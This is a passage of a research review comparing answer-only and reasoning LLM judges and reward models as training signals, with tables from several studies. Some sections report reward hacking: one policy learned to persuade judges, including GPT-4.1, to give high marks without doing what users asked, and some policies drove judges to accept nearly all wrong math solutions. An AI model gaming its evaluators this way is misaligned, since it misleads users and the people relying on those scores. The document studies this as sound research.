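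Another possible remedy is to keep the probability as the score but train it for that purpose. In *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025), the model writes its thoughts about one answer, and the score is the probability that it outputs "Yes" when asked whether the answer is good. Training fits these scores to preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula and accounts for variation in the written thoughts between attempts. By contrast, the single-answer model whose probabilities collapsed in *RRC* had learned only to produce the right label.

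### Small gains in a shopping search engine

Jiao, Dong and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba compared the two designs in a working product. In *SHE*, they trained a policy for the shopping site Taobao that decides whether a product fits a search query. The policy interprets the query and the product, checks the category and attributes, and then grades the match as bad, middling or good.

Human labels already supply a reward for the final grade, so a reward model only supplements it. The generative reward model, with 13 billion parameters, marked each step of the policy's reasoning right or wrong with an explanation. The measure is macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the three grades.

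| Reward | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| GRPO without a reward model | 77.04 |
| With a scalar reward model | 77.31 |
| With the generative reward model | 77.66 |

The generative model added 0.62 points and the scalar model 0.27. With about 13,000 test cases, the standard error of such a score is roughly 0.4 points, about as large as the gap between the two. The researchers do not report the scalar model's size or training data, so the models may differ in more than their design.

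It also avoids the problem that *RRC* addresses, converting a preference between two answers into a numerical reward, because a right-or-wrong verdict on one reasoning step can be used as a reward directly. The human labels were less informative about the two early steps, in which the policy interprets the query and the product, and in the main system Jiao and colleagues used the generative model only for those steps.

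## Answer-only and thinking judges as the training signal

Online DPO uses a judge's verdicts directly, without the conversion into scores that complicated the comparisons in *RRC*. Raychev and colleagues used online DPO to train creative-writing policies with answer-only and thinking judges. Both kinds of judge were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The thinking judges were more accurate at every size, but the answer-only judges usually produced better policies, as rated by a learned gold evaluator.

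### From Reddit votes to a training signal

LitBench pairs Reddit stories written for the same prompt and counts the one with more votes as better, although the voters never compared the two directly. The researchers trained a 32B Qwen3 model on 21,000 of these pairs, in both orders, to name the higher-voted story without reasoning. This model, the gold evaluator, then labelled about 21,800 further pairs of Reddit stories, and the smaller judges learned from its labels.

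The researchers then used each judge to train a policy by online DPO. The judge compared every pair of new stories in both orders, and the researchers dropped the pair if the two verdicts contradicted each other. A 4B judge in this experiment predicts a 32B model's verdict on which story Reddit users would vote for.

The answer-only judges learned by imitating the gold evaluator's verdicts, and the thinking judges learned by GRPO, with a reward for each correct verdict. GRPO worked much better for thinking judges than other methods. An untrained 4B thinking judge agreed with the gold evaluator on 60.0% of pairs. Training it on its own successful reasoning raised agreement to 60.7%, training it to imitate the reasoning of a 32B Qwen3 model raised it to 64.7%, and GRPO raised it to 83.2%.

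The researchers also tried doubling the reward for correct verdicts when a thinking judge was right in both orders. This had almost no effect because GRPO removes the overall scale of the rewards.

### How the Elo ratings work

Every ten steps, the policy wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts, which gave about 47 snapshots per run. The gold evaluator compared stories from different snapshots, and the researchers fitted one rating $R$ per snapshot to all the wins and losses. The fit is a Bradley-Terry model on the Elo scale:

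$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

If snapshot A beats B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is $400 \log_{10} 3 = 191$ points. If B beats C two times out of three, the gap between them is 120 points. The model then predicts a gap of 311 points between A and C, with A winning 86% of their comparisons.

One snapshot's rating is fixed at zero, and the others are relative to it. The researchers fitted ratings separately for each judge and each group of snapshots they compared, so a policy's ratings from its own judge and from the gold evaluator are on different scales. It is still informative when one rises while the other falls.

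### The reversal

The table compares the highest gold rating each policy reached with an answer-only judge and with a thinking judge of the same size. The last column converts the rating gap into the share of direct comparisons the answer-only policy should win.

| Policy | Judge | Answer-only lead at the peak | 95% interval | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
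| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

The answer-only judge produced a higher peak rating than the thinking judge in seven of the eight settings, and its mean lead across all eight was 126 points. Averaging each run's five best snapshots, which is less sensitive to one lucky rating, puts the answer-only judge ahead in the same seven settings, with a mean lead of 107 points. Policies trained with answer-only judges also declined less after their peak, losing 60 points by the end of training, compared with 130 for those trained with thinking judges.

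Five of the eight intervals exclude zero. But the researchers calculated them by resampling recorded comparisons from only one training run per judge in each setting, so the intervals do not account for variation between training runs.

The decline was clearest in larger policies. With a 4B thinking judge, the 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of the roughly 460 training steps, the 4B policy at about step 320 and the 8B policy at about step 130. A larger policy may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, although the study did not test this.

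### Judges with more and less training

In a separate experiment, the researchers saved a 4B thinking judge at several points in its own training and trained a policy with each version. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300. The 79.2% version trained a better policy than the 82.3% version, so choosing the judge with the highest accuracy would have led to a worse policy. However, this is one comparison between single runs, and it used 40,000 training prompts instead of the main experiment's 90,000.

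The researchers also compared trained 4B judges with the original Qwen3 models, which were not trained as judges. The ratings in this table come from a separate fit, so they cannot be compared with those of the main experiment.

| 4B judge | Peak gold rating of the policy |
|---|---|
| Answer-only, untrained | 476 |
| Thinking, untrained | 542 |
| Thinking, trained by GRPO | 803 |
| Answer-only, trained by imitation | 961 |

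Before the judges were trained, the thinking judge was slightly better for training a policy. The answer-only judge became better only after the two judges were trained with different methods. Training a policy against the trained thinking judge also led to typical overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

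At step 450, the policy from the untrained thinking judge trailed by 414 points to 577, but at step 460 it led by 542 to 501. Because ratings can swing by more than 100 points between neighbouring snapshots, comparisons at a single step are unreliable.

### Why a fixed test and a moving policy measure different things

The accuracy test uses human-written stories, while in training the judge compares stories by a policy whose style keeps shifting.

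Two equally accurate judges can train policies to behave in opposite ways. Suppose that in 20 of 100 test pairs, only the worse story opens with a stock phrase. One judge makes 20 mistakes scattered at random over the 100 pairs. The other makes its 20 mistakes on the pairs with the stock phrase, because it favors the phrase. Both are 80% accurate. The first judge still rejects the story with the phrase in about 16 of the 20 pairs, so its policy learns to avoid the phrase. The second prefers that story every time, so its policy uses the phrase more. If such pairs grow to 50 of every 100, the second judge's accuracy falls to 50%, although the judge has not changed.

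The DPO formula shows how much a single mistake matters. Let $\Delta$ be how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the better story than that of the worse one, both relative to the starting model. The loss is $\ell_+ = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ if the judge picks the better story and $\ell_- = -\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ if it picks the worse one. The difference between the resulting training gradients is

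$$\nabla \ell_- - \nabla \ell_+ = \beta\, \nabla\Delta$$

The damage from a mistake therefore depends on the pair, through $\nabla\Delta$. Mistakes add up when their gradients share a direction and partly cancel when they don't. The rule that drops contradictory verdicts also matters, since two judges may discard different pairs. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of their results, but they did not save the data needed to measure it.

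Experiments in mathematics show that the gap between test results and training results can be large. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B policy on problems whose answers are formulas, sets or matrices. A verifier compared each answer with a reference. Before training, the policy averaged 13.3 on a group of mathematics and science tests.

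| Verifier | Agreement with people | Policy, complex answers | Policy, simpler answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 6.0% | 16.3 | 28.7 |
| General-verifier, 1.5B | 82.7% | 9.5 | 29.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 31.8 | 30.5 |

On complex answers, the verifier that scored 82.7% left the policy worse than before training, while a program with 6.0% agreement improved it slightly. The program's agreement was so low because all 168 test items were cases where it disagreed with OpenAI's o3. On simpler, mostly numerical answers, the three verifiers trained policies of similar quality. A verifier's accuracy on one set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how useful it is on another.

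In the same work, Aggarwal and colleagues trained thinking reward models on answers sampled from the policy itself. These models produced better policies than reward models trained on other answers, and better policies than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B with no extra training. Training a judge on the policy's own answers may thus reduce the mismatch between the answers it learns from and those it later scores, although the policy still changes afterwards.

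### How far the result depends on the gold evaluator

The study did not include an answer-only judge trained by GRPO, which would have helped separate the effect of reasoning from that of the training method. The researchers suggest that GRPO, which rewards only the verdict, may teach reasoning that supports the right labels on human stories but fails on the policy's stories. This would resemble the spurious correctness measured in *R-Align*, but the researchers did not examine the reasoning to check this.

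The gold evaluator is also an answer-only Qwen3 model. On unfamiliar stories, it and the answer-only judges may fall back on preferences inherited from the original Qwen3 models. Part of the answer-only lead would then come from similar models agreeing with each other. One test, which nobody has run, would be to compare the gold evaluator with the untrained 32B model on human stories and on stories from early and late in policy training. If the two increasingly agree on the later stories, the effect of the gold evaluator's training is fading.

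The researchers checked a small sample with another judge, Qwen3-235B. They took the best snapshots of the 4B policies trained with 4B and 14B judges and compared 40 pairs of stories for each judge size. Qwen3-235B preferred the answer-only policy in 42 of 80 cases (52.5%), an inconclusive result with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%.

The gold ratings predict about 27 wins out of 40 for the 4B judge and 33 for the 14B judge, but the new judge gave 17 and 25. Chance does not easily explain shortfalls this large, so the answer-only lead is probably smaller under the new judge than under the gold evaluator. The check was limited because the new judge belongs to the same model family, used different instructions and saw each pair in only one order.

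A policy can also get a high gold rating despite repetitive output. With a 4B policy and a 4B judge, the answer-only policy at its peak opened 94% of its stories with the same line. It also repeated lines more often than the policy trained with the thinking judge. A judge that is shown only two stories at a time cannot detect that hundreds of others begin the same way.

The comparison of formats may also depend on $\beta$. With an answer-only judge, the peak rating rose from about 378 at $\beta = 0.1$ to 1,122 at $\beta = 0.002$, the smallest value tested. The researchers compared the formats at $\beta = 0.02$ and did not repeat the comparison at 0.002, the best setting for the answer-only judge.

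### The opposite result with a reasoning gold evaluator

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and Yale, reports a similar experiment with the opposite result. The gold evaluator was GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model from a different family than the Qwen3 judges. It scored answers to general chat prompts from 0 to 9, and the judges learned to predict these scores from about 164,000 examples. Some judges gave the score immediately. Others reasoned first, which they learned by imitating the gold evaluator's written reasoning and then by GRPO. The researchers then used each judge to train policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

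| Judge | Agreement with the gold evaluator | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate score, 14B | 87.8 | rises, then falls |
| Immediate score with the gold evaluator's criteria, 14B | 89.7 | rises, then falls |
| Reasoning, GRPO only, 4B | 85.1 | stays low or falls |
| Reasoning, GRPO only, 8B | 86.0 | stays low or falls |
| Reasoning, imitation then GRPO, 4B | 85.9 | keeps rising |
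| Reasoning, imitation then GRPO, 8B | 89.3 | keeps rising |

Agreement, measured here by Krippendorff's alpha (100 is perfect, 0 is chance), again failed to predict the training result. The judge with the highest agreement trained policies whose performance declined, and two 4B reasoning judges less than a point apart in agreement trained policies that moved in opposite directions.

The length of the reasoning also mattered. An 8B judge that wrote about 980 tokens trained better policies on average than one that wrote about 200, and a judge that wrote about 43 did worst.

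These results are compatible with those of Raychev and colleagues, whose thinking judges also learned by GRPO without imitating the gold evaluator's reasoning. An answer-only gold evaluator has no reasoning to imitate. In both studies, the judges that worked most like the gold evaluator did best, which is a reason to question the gold evaluator as well as the judges.

The best policies' gold scores rose slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then jumped. Liu and colleagues read over 100 outputs from one of these policies, a Llama-3.1-8B model, and found that it had learned to persuade judges that its answers deserved high marks without doing what the user asked. The policy also persuaded GPT-4.1, which gave it 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, close to the 92.4% for OpenAI's o3. The reasoning judges therefore prevented a decline in the gold score but did not produce a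 more useful policy. Changing the gold evaluator's instructions did not fix the problem.

The same pattern appeared when the judges compared two answers. An 8B reasoning judge reached 94.8% accuracy and an immediate judge reached 90.0%. Only the policy trained with the reasoning judge kept improving according to the gold evaluator, though it too learned to mislead its judge. Training with comparisons took about six times as long.

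### Changing the format or the training method alone

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, avoided the difference in training method by using judges without special training. Each judge checked a policy's answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met. The researchers had the same judge write a critique before its verdict, after it, or not at all. They trained two small Qwen policies by GRPO on medical and scientific questions and graded them with GPT-OSS-120B.

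Writing the critique after the verdict gave the best policy in 12 of 16 settings. Between the other two formats, the verdict alone won eight times and the critique first seven, with one tie. The average policy scores, out of 100, show how small the differences are:

| Judge | Critique first | Verdict only | Verdict, then critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.1 | 34.9 | 35.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 35.2 | 35.0 | 35.3 |

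The weaker judge did worst when it wrote its critique first, perhaps because a mistake in the critique carried over into the verdict. The format made almost no difference for GPT-OSS-20B. It is a reasoning model, so it may think before writing in any of the three formats.

The study also found that GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate in all four settings tested when it rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false, but the ratings trained the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings produce fewer ties, so GRPO gets a signal from more groups of answers.

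A judge's training method can matter even if its format stays the same. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) used differently trained judges to pick the best of eight answers to creative-writing prompts. Answers picked by a GRPO-trained judge won 55.6% of comparisons with reference answers, and those picked by a judge trained with a form of self-distillation won 7.6 points more. The paper did not train policies with the judges, but the difference suggests that the lead of answer-only judges may not come entirely from their format.

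*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai et al., 2026) compares a scalar model with a thinking judge that scores several answers at once, both trained from the same 4B Qwen3 model on the same data. It also introduces LatentRM, a hybrid in which one model writes reasoning about the answers and a second, scalar model reads that reasoning and scores the answers. The first model earns more reward when its reasoning helps the scalar model rank the answers correctly.

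The thinking judge scored higher than the scalar model on RM-Bench (81.3 to 75.7) but lower on the checkable prompts of PPE (64.0 to 65.8). After 100 steps of GRPO, the hybrid's policy won 58.5% of comparisons with the scalar model's policy and 51.5% of those with the thinking judge's policy. It won fewer, 56.9%, against the untrained policy, so the researchers conclude that training with the scalar model made the policy worse.

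The evidence for a decline is weak. With about 1,000 comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, as large as the gap between 58.5% and 56.9%. The thinking judge's lead over the scalar model is larger. But all the results come from one training run per model and one evaluator, another Qwen model, and the study did not include an answer-only judge.

### Larger judges and larger policies

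Raychev and colleagues found that, for a 4B policy, larger answer-only judges gave better results even when the judge was much larger than the policy. The peak gold rating was 1,488 with a 4B judge, 1,549 with an 8B judge and 1,719 with a 14B judge. Thinking judges improved less consistently with size, with peaks of 1,507 at 8B and 1,451 at 14B.

They also fitted a simple formula to the 16 runs in the main comparison. With answer-only judges, doubling the policy's size was associated with 176 more points and doubling the judge's size with 136 more. With thinking judges, the figures were 119 and 116. Because the formula has six coefficients fitted to only 16 runs, it describes these runs but is a weak basis for predictions. Part of the policy-size effect may also come from larger models writing better stories before any training.

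*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 experiments, policy size had only a weak effect on overoptimization. Those experiments used two policy sizes and scalar reward models.

The best way to split parameters between the policy and the judge may depend on the kind of judge. Among answer-only runs, an 8B policy with a 4B judge scored higher (1,645, averaged over its five best snapshots) than a 4B policy with an 8B judge (1,513). Among thinking runs, the 4B policy with the 8B judge scored higher, 1,488 to 1,402. Both splits have the same total number of parameters, but they don't necessarily use the same amount of computation, especially when the judge writes out its reasoning.

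Larger judges were also more robust in mathematics. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies by GRPO on grade-school word problems. The judge was asked whether each solution was correct, without seeing a reference answer, and the reward was computed from its probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The first column of results gives the probability that, before training, the judge scored a random correct solution above a random incorrect one.

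| Policy | Judge | Right above wrong | Wrong solutions accepted, start to late training | Policy accuracy, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 74% | 45% to 99% | 33% to 9% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 3B | 84% | 27% to 86% | 33% to 25% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | 89% | 16% to 47% | 33% to 33% |
| 1.5B | Qwen3, 0.6B | 70% | 55% to 99% | 61% to 47% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68% | 56% to 98% | 61% to 43% |
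| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 3B | 81% | 36% to 78% | 61% to 59% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | 87% | 22% to 54% | 61% to 61% |

Even the 7B judge did not improve either policy. To check whether the judges were the cause, Wang also rewarded the policies for truly correct answers. The 1.5B policy then gained 5.4 points, so the judge's errors had hindered its learning. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it may have been too weak to learn in such a short run.

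The judge's own ability seemed to matter more than its size relative to the policy. The 0.5B policy fooled a 3B judge, six times its size, 3.5 times as fast as the 1.5B policy fooled a 7B judge, five times its size. If the size ratio decided the outcome, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long to fool. But with only 12 combinations of policy and judge, Wang could not separate the two explanations statistically. Judges of similar size from different model families also differed. With the same 0.5B policy, a 7B OLMo judge came to accept 89% of wrong solutions and an 8B Llama judge 76%, compared with 47% for the 7B Qwen judge.

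Larger reward models also seem to help in image and video generation. *RewardDance* (2025) scaled a reward model up to 26 billion parameters and found that the large versions kept giving varied scores throughout reinforcement learning, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the generator had not settled on one type of high-scoring image. In language, Liu and colleagues found that larger judges without reasoning delayed the policy's decline and raised its peak, but even the 14B judge did not prevent the decline.
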